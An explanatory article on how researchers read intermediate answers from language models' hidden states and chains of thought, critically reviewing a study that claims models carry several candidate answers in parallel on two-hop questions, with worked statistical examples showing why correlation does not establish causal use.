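# What correlational evidence from intermediate answers can show about reasoning

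## How can an answer be read before the model gives it?

An intermediate answer is one that researchers read from a language model before it produces its final output. It may answer a sub-question, such as the name of a country when the model has to give that country's calling code, or it may be a provisional answer to the whole question. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times before it produces a word. Researchers have several ways to turn the intermediate lists back into words, and what they find often agrees with the final answer. Many studies take this agreement as evidence that the model works in steps, weighs several possibilities at once, or settled on an answer early. The agreement is only a correlation, and the conclusions it can support depend partly on how each reading method works.

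### One question through a transformer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes it with "Austin". This is a two-hop question, because the second step (finding the capital of Texas) needs the result of the first (finding the state that contains Dallas). The correct result of the first step, Texas, is called the bridge entity, and it does not appear in the prompt.

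Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, an older transformer from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a small neural network called an MLP. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so information about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is". The MLP works on each position separately.

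Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the hidden state of that layer, and with hₗ for the hidden state and Fₗ for the contribution of layer l, the update is

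hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the final position (it rescales the numbers to a standard range) and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. With only three candidates, logits of 5 for Austin, 3 for Houston and 1 for Texas would give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. This whole process, from tokens to probabilities, is one forward pass and yields one token. To write a sentence, the model appends that token to the text and runs again.

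Every hidden state has the same length as the final one, so a researcher can apply the output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so if a model computes "Texas" at layer 30, any computation that uses "Texas" to find "Austin" has to happen above layer 30.

Researchers look for intermediate answers in three places. The first is a single forward pass, where they compare layers to see whether Texas is readable at an earlier layer than Austin. The second is a written chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it replies. Researchers cut this text off at various points and check what answer the model would give there. The third is the latent steps that some models can take, in which they feed a hidden vector back in as the next input instead of a written token. These steps leave no text, so they can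 be read only by decoding the vector. "Early" can therefore mean a lower layer, an earlier sentence, or an earlier latent step.

### Methods of reading

The simplest method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. It takes the hidden state of a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

logit lens(hₗ) = W · normalise(hₗ)

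where W is the model's own output matrix. The input is one hidden state, and the output is a logit for every token in the vocabulary. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, this amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. On GPT-2 the results were surprisingly readable. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and the distribution was often close to the final one well before the top of the stack.

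This method was not guaranteed to work. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model in which every layer first rotates the vector. That model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, with all the information intact, but the lens would return gibberish. The post tentatively attributes the lens's success to the fact that layers add to the vector and training penalises large weights, so the model tends to keep one coordinate system and change its prediction gradually. The post also gives a clear example of the lens missing information. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word appears in the lens only in the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information to copy the word, in a form that the lens could not display at that position.

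The lens does worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that for the openly available models BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they measured a systematic bias towards some words over others of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, where zero would mean no bias. The same measure between a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. They developed the tuned lens, which greatly reduces this bias by training a correction for each layer (a matrix and an added constant) to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Because the correction is trained to match the final output, it suits provisional answers better than the results of sub-questions. For example, a correction trained to predict "Austin" would not necessarily show "Texas".

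Both lenses score single tokens, but many answers are longer than one token. For those, researchers pick one token, usually the first, to represent the whole answer. If that token is only a letter or two, several answers can share it.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model as its own decoder. They run it on the original prompt, save a hidden state, and transform that state if necessary. They then run the model on a second prompt, written to draw out the information of interest, and overwrite the hidden state at a chosen position and layer with the saved one. The model continues from there and generates ordinary text. The second prompt might be a string of repetitions, in which the model has to repeat whatever the saved state represents, or it might be "The capital of X is" with the saved state in place of X. From about layer 10 upwards, the repetition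 prompt recovered the final predictions of four models more accurately than the logit lens or a tuned lens did.

Patchscopes can also add information. If a hidden state encoding Texas is transplanted into "The capital of X is" and the model generates "Austin", the hidden state need not have contained Austin, because the layers above the transplant could have retrieved it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later computation. Their scoring also favored Patchscopes. They tested twelve tasks, such as naming a country's currency, and Patchscopes significantly outperformed a trained probe on six. But they counted Patchscopes as correct if a transplant into any layer produced the answer within 20 generated tokens, while the probe had one guess.

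A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations. The researcher collects hidden states, labels each with the quantity of interest (here, perhaps, the state a city is in), trains a classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can find information in any coordinate system, if the researcher knows what to look for and has enough labelled examples. However, a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the hidden states encode. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) states the standard version of this concern, which is that a large enough probe may learn the task itself. A probe trained to output state capitals could learn the link from Dallas to Austin from its own training examples, and would then output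 "Austin" for a hidden state that encoded only Dallas.

Written reasoning allows a more direct method. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut a model's chain of thought at an intermediate step, add a prompt that asks for the answer at once, and turn the logits of the options A to D into probabilities. This forced answer requires no training and no access to hidden states, only the output logits. But the model runs a few more forward passes after the cut, with the question and all the reasoning so far available to it, so it may have computed a correct forced answer only after being asked. The interruption is also unusual for the model, which Boppana and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why forced answers fell behind probes in their smaller models.

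The same study also trained probes to predict the model's own final choice from a partial chain. Probes that used the hidden state of a single token performed near chance, while probes that used a weighted combination of all the tokens so far succeeded. A probe may therefore fail because it reads too little of the model, even when the answer is present.

Researchers call an answer decodable when at least one of these methods recovers it from a hidden state. The term does not imply that the model uses the answer.

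### Comparing two sets of answers

An answer distribution is a list of candidates with a score or probability for each. When two distributions cover the same candidates, such as those for a provisional and a final answer to one question, a researcher can check whether the top candidate is the same or how highly the earlier distribution ranks the final top candidate. When they cover different things, such as countries in a middle layer and capitals in the last, the researcher first has to pair the candidates, France with Paris and Italy with Rome. The researcher can then check whether high-scoring countries go with high-scoring capitals.

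Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where a person was born. A middle layer gives France a logit of 6, Italy 4 and Spain 2. The last layer gives Paris 9, Rome 4 and Madrid 2.

Spearman's rank correlation ignores the scores and compares only the order. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here both lists have the same order, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. If Madrid and Rome swapped places in one list, the differences would be 0, 1 and 1, and ρ would be 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. If one list were the exact reverse of the other, ρ would be −1. Three items are far too few for a real test, because two random orderings would match perfectly one time in six.

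R² takes the sizes of the scores into account. It measures how much of the variation in one set of numbers a prediction from the other set captures:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

The best straight line through the three pairs multiplies the country's logit by 1.75 and subtracts 2. It predicts 8.5, 5 and 1.5 for the three capitals, and the squared errors add up to 1.5. The squared distances of the capitals' scores from their mean of 5 add up to 26, so R² is 1 − 1.5/26, or 0.94. If Paris had scored 30 instead of 9, the order would be the same and ρ would still be 1, but the best line would fit less well and R² would drop to 0.80.

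A line usually fits three points fairly well, so a careful study fits its prediction on some prompts and calculates R² on others. R² on those other prompts is negative if the predictions are worse than guessing the mean. The items compared can be the candidates within one prompt, as above, or many prompts for a single candidate, and a high R² for one comparison does not imply a high R² for the other.

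Neither measure shows whether the model uses the intermediate answer, since a common cause would also make the two lists agree. To test use, researchers have to intervene by setting an internal state to a chosen value, often taken from another run, and letting the rest of the model run on from it. In an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally, the model processes one input while selected variables hold the values they would have had under a different input. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with the Dallas question. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the internal components that represented California. Then, in the original run, they suppressed the Texas components and activated the California ones, and the output changed to "Sacramento". According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024),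 copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted state into an intact run tests whether the original was necessary. Either result can mislead, partly because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the transplanted value may not fit its new context and a redundant circuit may produce the same behaviour without it.

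### Sequential and parallel

Even if the intermediate answer plays a part, we still need to know what kind of computation it belongs to. The word "parallel" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write a two-hop question as g(f(x)), where f maps Dallas to Texas and g maps Texas to Austin. A model uses sequential hops if it computes f(x) and then applies g to the result. It could also associate x directly with the answer, without computing Texas as an intermediate step. A model might learn this association simply because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur together in its training text.

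Parallel candidates are possible intermediate answers that the model carries at once, each contributing to the final answer that follows from it. In the birthplace example, France, Italy and Spain are all active to some degree, and each raises the score of its own capital. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) proposes that models answer two-hop questions this way.

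A model can also use parallel routes, in which a stepwise computation and a direct association produce the same answer at the same time. In the Dallas case, where there is only one candidate state, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and alongside it a "shortcut" that bypassed Texas.

None of these excludes the others. A deliberately simple model of the last stage makes this visible. Let **a** be the list of country scores after the first step, let G be a table that converts country scores into capital scores, and let **d** be whatever a direct association adds to each capital. The final scores are then

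final = G**a** + **d**

The term G**a** is sequential because G operates on **a**, the output of the first step. Suppose **a** is 0.6 for France, 0.3 for Italy and 0.1 for Spain, and G passes each score on to the matching capital. Paris then receives 0.6, Rome 0.3 and Madrid 0.1, so the model has carried three candidates through two steps in order. If **d** then adds 0.2 to Paris because the person's name often appears near that word, the model is also using a second, direct route. Setting **d** to zero leaves only the stepwise route. If G is set to zero instead, only the direct association remains, and the country scores contribute nothing to the answer, even though they could still be perfectly decodable and could still rise and fall with the capital scores from one prompt to the next.

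## How closely do intermediate and final answers agree?

In the Dallas question, a researcher can check whether one word, Texas, becomes readable before Austin. Shalev and colleagues instead compared whole lists of candidates. They read the scores of 117 countries from a model's middle layers and the scores of the possible final answers from its last layer, then measured how well the first set of scores predicted the second. The two sets often agreed closely, but the agreement varied a lot between models and question types, and the study's two measures sometimes conflicted.

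### The hypothesis

Shalev and colleagues use the running example of asking a model for the first letter of the colour of a banana. They propose that the model holds several candidate colours at once, such as yellow, brown and green, and that the second step acts on all of them together. They call this distributional reasoning and liken it to spreading activation, a theory from cognitive psychology in which thinking of one concept partly activates the concepts connected to it.

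In their notation, a two-hop question works as follows:

A1 = f(subject)

A2 = Q2 × A1

A1 and A2 are the lists of logits for all candidate intermediate and final answers, respectively. The function f represents the first question and maps a subject, such as a person, to scores for countries. Q2 is a matrix with one row for each final answer and one column for each intermediate answer, and it depends only on the second question. The subject can therefore affect the final answer only through A1. If the second question asks for a calling code, the same matrix should work for a French singer and a Kenyan runner. The hypothesis corresponds to the simple model G**a** + **d** with only the stepwise term G**a**, without the direct association **d**.

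### The data

The questions come from Compositional Celebrities, a dataset by Ofir Press and colleagues. Shalev and colleagues used 6,547 prompts of 14 types, each asking for an attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as its capital, currency, latitude or name in Russian. To make the model answer immediately, they followed each question with the beginning of a reply, for example "The calling code is +". They tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Meta's Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B.

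They read the scores with the logit lens and represented each answer by a single token, generally the first token of the answer as it would follow the prompt. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, this token was the first digit, so A2 had only nine entries, 1 to 9, and Q2 had 9 × 117 = 1,053 weights.

A2 contains the scores the model gave, whether or not its answer was correct. The study does not report how often the models were right, so its results concern only how well each model's answers agree with each other.

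### Predicting the final scores

For every question type and layer, Shalev and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the final A2 from that layer's A1. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts and tests the regression on each part after fitting it on the other four. Each question type had about 470 prompts on average. They calculated R² across prompts for each final answer, then averaged the results. The R² for the digit 3, for example, measures how well the country scores predict which celebrities get a high or low score for 3.

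From about two thirds of the way through the models' layers, the mean R² over the 14 question types was above 0.5, so the country scores accounted for more than half of the variation in the final scores. At that depth, the mean was about 0.58 for Llama-2-13B, 0.54 for Llama-2-7B, 0.61 for Mistral-7B and 0.53 for Llama-3-8B. The highest single R² was 0.86, for calling codes at layer 25 of Llama-2-13B.

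That result is for a fairly easy target. Calling codes that start with 2 belong mostly to African countries, and those that start with 3 or 4 to European ones, so a regression can often predict the first digit from the region alone. Llama-3-8B reached only 0.56 on the same questions. One possible reason is that its tokens can hold up to three digits, so its candidates may have been whole codes, but the study does not discuss the difference in scores.

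The regressions did worst on questions that asked for the country's name in another language. Across the four models and five languages, R² averaged about 0.40 on these questions, compared with about 0.65 on the other nine types. This is surprising, since a country and its name are so closely linked. The first token may be a poor substitute for the whole name, especially in scripts that the models split into very small pieces.

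Shalev and colleagues then repeated the regressions, replacing the middle-layer scores of the countries with those of the final answers. On average, the middle-layer scores of "France" and the other countries predicted the eventual calling code better than those of the calling codes did. The researchers take this as support for the view that the intermediate answers help to form the final ones.

However, for calling codes in Llama-2-13B, the regression on country logits had 117 inputs and the other had only nine. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the normalised hidden state, so 117 logits give a regression many more measurements of that state than nine do. This difference could explain some of the countries' advantage.

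It would help to have a control that tries to predict the calling codes from the middle-layer scores of 117 unrelated tokens, such as names of animals or household objects. If these did nearly as well, the high R² would have little to do with countries. The study's main text and appendices contain no such control. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) made a related comparison with trained probes and found that the intermediate entity was barely easier to recover than an arbitrary other fact about the first entity. It used different models and a different reading method, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that the missing control could matter.

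### From countries to final answers

The regressions compare two points in the model, but Shalev and colleagues also followed the scores from layer to layer. After the middle layers, the scores of several countries rise together. The most relevant country sometimes becomes the most probable next token, although a country name would make no sense after "The calling code is +". In later layers, the countries' scores fall while those of the final answers rise, until the output. With the banana question, Llama-2-13B switched from colours to letters around layer 30 of 40.

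An experiment in the appendix helps to locate this switch. At one layer at a time, they replaced the hidden states at every position except the last with zeros and let the model run on. They then compared the new probability of the model's original top token with its old one:

intervention score = 1 − new probability / old probability

For example, if the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.75. In Llama-2-13B, the average score fell sharply after layer 15 and was minimal from layer 25 onwards. By then the last position evidently held nearly all the information needed, and the earlier positions, including the one with the celebrity's name, no longer mattered much. Shalev and colleagues conclude that the switch happens entirely at the last position, and they attribute most of it to the MLPs.

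This intervention does not test the hypothesis, because it removes the earlier positions but leaves the last one intact. The model could still be using either any country scores or any early traces of the calling code that the last position contains.

### Matching order

A high R² does not show that several candidates are involved. If the regression can identify France as the top country from A1, it can predict a high score for 3 without using information about the second or third country. The case for parallel candidates depends more on the order of the scores.

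For each prompt, Shalev and colleagues sorted the countries by their score in a given layer, then listed the final-layer scores of the matching answers in the same order. They averaged each list over prompts, kept the top ten positions, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two averages. They reason that if a model activates only "yellow" and then "y", the two might be unconnected, since both are attributes of a banana. If it activates "yellow", "brown" and "green" and then "y", "b" and "g" in the same order, it is harder to argue that they are unconnected.

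The following table gives both measures at two thirds of each model's depth. Each cell shows R², then the rank correlation ρ.

| Question asks for | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling code | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.99 | 0.56 / 0.99 |
| Internet domain | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.99 | 0.60 / 0.99 | 0.59 / 1.00 |
| Longitude | 0.54 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 0.58 |
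| Latitude | 0.78 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.24 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.77 |
| Currency abbreviation | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.94 |
| Currency name | 0.75 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.77 |
| Currency symbol | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.68 / −0.18 | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.59 |
| Numeric country code | 0.52 / 0.10 | 0.64 / −0.96 | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.58 / −0.44 |
| Capital | 0.59 / 0.99 | 0.39 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.59 / −0.10 |
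| Russian name | 0.22 / 0.95 | 0.32 / 0.98 | 0.46 / 0.95 | 0.26 / −0.68 |
| Japanese name | 0.45 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.88 |
| Urdu name | 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.49 / −0.28 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.36 / −0.48 |
| Spanish name | 0.30 / 0.93 | 0.35 / 0.95 | 0.42 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 0.96 |
| Estonian name | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.02 | 0.33 / 0.37 |

ρ is 0.9 or higher in 33 of the 56 combinations of model and question type, and negative in seven. Llama-3-8B, the newest of the four models, accounts for four of the seven negative correlations but only four of the 33 high ones. Its average ρ over question types is about 0.44, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2-13B. The correlation for capitals, perhaps the most natural two-hop question in the set, is nearly perfect in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B but absent in Llama-3-8B.

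The correlation can also depend heavily on the choice of layer. For internet domains in Llama-2-7B, ρ is −0.85 halfway up the model and 0.99 at two thirds. This is consistent with Shalev and colleagues' claim, which is that the orders match only from two thirds onwards.

The two measures also disagree in some cases. For numeric country codes in Llama-2-7B, the regression reaches an R² of 0.64 while the order is almost exactly reversed. For Russian names in Llama-2-13B, the order matches almost perfectly, but R² is only 0.22. R² can be high despite the reversed order because the regression's weights are not constrained to connect each country with its own code, and the study does not report whether they do. A good linear fit is therefore weaker evidence for the proposed Q2 than it may seem, because the hypothesis requires a matrix that links each country with its own attribute.

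The averaging also makes the high correlations hard to interpret. Suppose that each step down the country ranking lowers the score of the matching answer by 0.1 on average, and that each score also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1. In a single prompt with ten candidates, the correlation between rank and score would typically be only about 0.28. Averaging 470 such prompts first would cancel most of the random variation and raise the correlation to about 0.99. A value near 1 therefore shows a consistent tendency across many prompts, but not that a model handling one question activates ten countries and then ten answers in the same order. Shalev and colleagues plot the pattern for the single banana prompt, but all the correlations they report for the birthplace questions come from averages.

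The calling codes of France, Italy and Spain are 33, 39 and 34, and in Llama-2-13B the token for all three is 3. When all three countries are active, the output does not show whether each one contributed to its own answer. The correlation of 1.00 for calling codes is therefore less informative than the 0.99 for capitals, where the answers are mostly different words.

### Questions without known answers

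The models had probably seen many of these celebrities in training and might have learned some of the final answers directly. To isolate the second step, Shalev and colleagues ran two tests on questions that the models could not answer from memory.

In the first, they had Google's Gemini generate names for 100 invented people, such as Scarlett Evans and Lucas Ramirez, and put each name into all 14 question types. They fitted the regressions on the real celebrities only, this time with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and applied them to the invented people without refitting. The mean R² stayed above 0.3. For individual question types, R² ranged from 0.06, for Urdu names in Llama-3-8B, to 0.68, for calling codes in Mistral-7B. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, it was 0.61, down from 0.86.

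This is the strongest result in the study, because it tests the claim that Q2 does not depend on the subject. A regression that had only picked up facts about particular celebrities should fail on people who do not exist. Shalev and colleagues also suggest that the reasoning process is independent of the model's training data. That is too broad, since the model must have learned in training which calling code belongs to which country. The names are also not entirely neutral. A surname like Ramirez may suggest certain countries, and perhaps their currencies and calling codes. At least one name on the list, Ryan Lewis, belongs to a well-known music producer.

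The second test used 1,000 real names with questions about unusual attributes: the colour of the person's favourite fruit, the first letter of that fruit, and the first letter of their favourite vegetable. The intermediate answers were fruits or vegetables instead of countries. In Llama-2-13B, the mean R² was 0.45 for fruit colours, 0.28 for the first letters of fruits and 0.41 for the first letters of vegetables. The other three models scored between 0.33 and 0.56.

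This test shows that a moderate linear relation also exists when the intermediate answers are not countries and the model is presumably guessing. It does not show that a matrix fitted on one set of subjects works for another, because the researchers fitted new regressions on the new prompts. Shalev and colleagues assume, without checking, that the training data contain little about celebrities' favourite fruits.

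### The conclusion and its limits

Shalev and colleagues infer from the country scores, the matching order and the two tests that the models carry parallel candidates, which they call parallel reasoning paths. In their limitations section, they call the statistical analyses "quite convincing" but acknowledge that these "do not show direct causality". The study never changes a country's score to see whether the matching final answer changes with it. The matching order doesn't show causality either, since a common cause could produce it.

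The paper lists three other limits. All the questions have a similar structure, and questions with a different structure could give different results. Models may use several strategies and combine them, depending on the prompt and the subject. The method also needs intermediate answers that a single token can represent, which rules out categories such as years.

The restriction to countries may matter. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on two-hop questions and counted how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing down the intermediate answer. The best models did this in over 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only about 6% when it was a year. Yang and colleagues also found the intermediate answer in the hidden states more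 often for the kinds of question that models answered well, so it was most worth looking for when it was a country. They also showed that the dataset by Press and colleagues, from which Shalev and colleagues took their celebrities, is prone to shortcuts because it does not exclude people whose names appear with the final answer in training text.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the regressions or the rank correlations on larger or newer models. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes many studies of how models combine facts internally, but its account of them does not mention distributional reasoning. The numbers therefore come from four models from 2023 and 2024, and the weak rank correlations of Llama-3-8B make it hard to predict the results for a current model.

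## What else could produce the agreement?

The agreement that Shalev and colleagues measured would appear in a model that first finds the country and then uses it to find the capital, but also in a model that computes the country scores and never uses them. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers, except where they name a study.

### A common cause

Let **s** be the evidence about the subject that the model has extracted from the prompt, written as a list of numbers. Suppose the country scores in a middle layer are

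**a₁** = U**s**

where the matrix U turns the evidence into one score per country. The final scores then come from two routes:

**a₂** = βQ**a₁** + (1 − β)QU**s**

Q maps each country's score to its capital, and β is the share of the final scores that comes through **a₁**. If β is 1, the model relies entirely on the country scores, as distributional reasoning requires. If β is 0, the capital scores come directly from **s**, and the country scores don't affect them. In the earlier formula G**a** + **d**, the stepwise term is βQ**a₁** and the direct association **d** is (1 − β)QU**s**.

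Replacing **a₁** with U**s** gives

**a₂** = βQU**s** + (1 − β)QU**s** = QU**s**

and β disappears. A regression of **a₂** on **a₁** returns the same Q and an R² of 1 whatever β is, as long as the country scores vary enough between prompts to determine Q. Collecting more prompts does not help, because every new pair of lists also satisfies **a₂** = Q**a₁**.

To tell the values of β apart, something has to change **a₁** while **s** stays the same. If a researcher adds a change **δ** to the country scores, the final scores become

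**a₂** = βQ(U**s** + **δ**) + (1 − β)QU**s** = QU**s** + βQ**δ**

and move by βQ**δ**. Suppose France, Italy and Spain score 3, 2 and 1, and each capital inherits its country's score. The researcher then raises Italy from 2 to 5.

| β | Paris, Rome, Madrid before | Paris, Rome, Madrid after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 5, 1 |
| 0.5 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3.5, 1 |
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |

The three models are identical until the researcher intervenes. Afterwards Rome overtakes Paris in two of them, so the size of the change matters as well as whether the answer switches.

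Ordinary prompts cannot supply **δ**. The model computes the country scores from the prompt, so a name that raises Italy's score does so by changing **s**, which also raises Rome's score by the direct route. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate. Here, all values of β belong to the same equivalence class. The paper's example is a hidden state that accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request, though earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the hidden state and the refusal.

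The derivation assumes that the direct route gives each capital exactly the score that the stepwise route would. A real direct route would match only roughly, so R² would fall below 1. But the published values average between 0.5 and 0.6, so a rough match would be enough to produce them.

### Where a direct route could come from

An obvious possible source of the agreement is training text that mentions a person together with the final answer. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and found that for 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, at least one document contained both the person's name and the final answer. The share was 100% for capitals and 97% for calling codes, but only 21% for Urdu country names. It was also 100% for latitudes and longitudes, but that probably means little, since a number like 48 can appear in any long document.

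If these associations explained most of the fit, R² should have been lowest for the Urdu questions. Averaged over the four models, it was higher for Urdu names (0.48) than for Spanish names (0.36), although 97% of the Spanish questions had the name and the answer in the same document. Representing country names by a single token makes this comparison unreliable, but the result suggests that memorised links between a particular person and a particular answer are not the whole explanation.

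A direct route could also use more general information. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested whether a linear function of a subject's hidden state could reproduce a model's answers to one-step questions. For almost half of the relations, the function matched the model's answer over 60% of the time, but it did badly on others, such as the CEO of a company. The direct term QU**s** is a linear function of this kind. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the function for each relation to the subjects of every other relation and found that the functions extract broad properties that several relations share. For example, the functions for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both extract a general "country of X" property.

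Such a property is a good candidate for the common cause **s**. A person's hidden state could contain a general association with France, from which the model derives both "France" in the middle layers and "Paris" at the end. This complicates the meaning of β = 0, because the model would still be using information about the country, but not in the form of the country scores that the logit lens displays.

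Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that two different transformers can answer the same chains of questions without error. The first holds one entity at a time and looks up the next at each layer, for example going from a person to their country to its capital. With N subjects and R relations, its MLPs need a width proportional to N × R. The second stores the answers to every possible chain in the subject's own vector, and each layer discards answers the question did not ask for. For chains of k steps, this vector's length grows with Rᵏ log N, so 50 relations and two steps would mean storing 2,500 answers per subject.

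The proof shows only what is possible, not which design a trained language model uses. Storing every chain would take a lot of capacity, but a model might store only the common ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on synthetic facts and found that the learned vector of a subject was approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes. If a singer's vector contains one part for France and another for Paris, both can be decoded without either having been computed from the other.

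### Averaging can imitate parallel candidates

If a common cause produces the agreement, the model may not use the country scores at all. There is a separate problem with the claim that it carries several candidates at once. Suppose a middle layer always ranks three countries, but the second step follows only one of them. It follows the first-ranked country in 70% of runs, the second-ranked in 20% and the third-ranked in 10%. In each run, it gives that country's capital a score of 1 and the other capitals 0.

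| Share of runs | Capital of first-ranked country | Capital of second | Capital of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The averages fall in the same order as the countries, so the rank correlation between the two is exactly 1, even though no run activates two capitals. Within a single run the correlation is 0.87, 0 or −0.87, depending on which country the model follows, and the mean across runs is only 0.52.

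A high R² also can't rule out runs in which the model activates only one candidate at each step. If it activates only France and then only Paris for a French singer, and only Kenya and then only Nairobi for a Kenyan runner, a matrix that links each country to its capital predicts every final score exactly.

The correlations that Shalev and colleagues report for the birthplace questions come from averages of this kind. Many are significant at p < 0.001, including the correlation of −0.96 for numeric country codes in Llama-2-7B. This significance level applies to the ten averaged positions and does not show how often single prompts follow the same order. The error bars in the study's summary plot do not show this either, because they describe the spread between the 14 question types.

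This can happen with real models. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens on Llama 3 (3B) to find the intermediate answer's rank among all tokens at each layer. When they averaged 1 divided by the rank over all the questions the model answered correctly, the intermediate answer had a clear peak in the middle layers. But in 82% of individual cases, the intermediate answer either reached first or second place or never made the top ten. The antonym was readable in nearly every example when the task was to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, but the director was almost never readable when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. The average curve therefore combines two groups of questions and describes few of them well.

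### Further sources of agreement

The two sets of scores would have something in common even without any particular route from countries to capitals, because a transformer carries its hidden states forward. *Deja Vu* (2023) measured this in OPT, a family of open models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vector that a layer adds is much shorter than the vector already there and roughly at right angles to it, so the similarity between a state and its updated version is close to 1. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 0.95 between neighbouring layers in the later part of a model.

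Information about France that is present two thirds of the way through the model may still be there at the end, so the last layer can correlate with it whether or not any layer in between has used it. Suppose every layer adds a vector a quarter as long as the current state and at right angles to it. Neighbouring states then have a similarity of 0.97. After 13 such layers, roughly the last third of Llama-2-13B, the similarity with the starting state is still 0.67. Some of the similarity between layers might come from a component that is the same for every prompt, which would not help to predict differences between people. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracted each layer's average vector first and still found neighbouring states relatively similar, more so in larger models.

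Related words can also have similar output vectors. A token's logit depends on its row in the output matrix, so if the rows for "France" and "Paris" point in similar directions, a hidden state that raises one token's logit will tend to raise the other's. Ravfogel and colleagues cite evidence that models learn correlated vectors for related entities. Suppose each capital's row is half its country's row plus an unrelated part. Before the unrelated parts are added, a state that scores France 6, Italy 4 and Spain 2 gives Paris 3, Rome 2 and Madrid 1, so the capitals rank in the same order as their countries even though no second step has taken place.

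Similarity between a country's name and the answer might contribute to the results for capitals, but it is a poor explanation of the regressions as a whole. The fit was best for calling codes, even though the digit 3 has no obvious similarity to "France", and worst for country names in other languages, where one would expect the words to be most similar.

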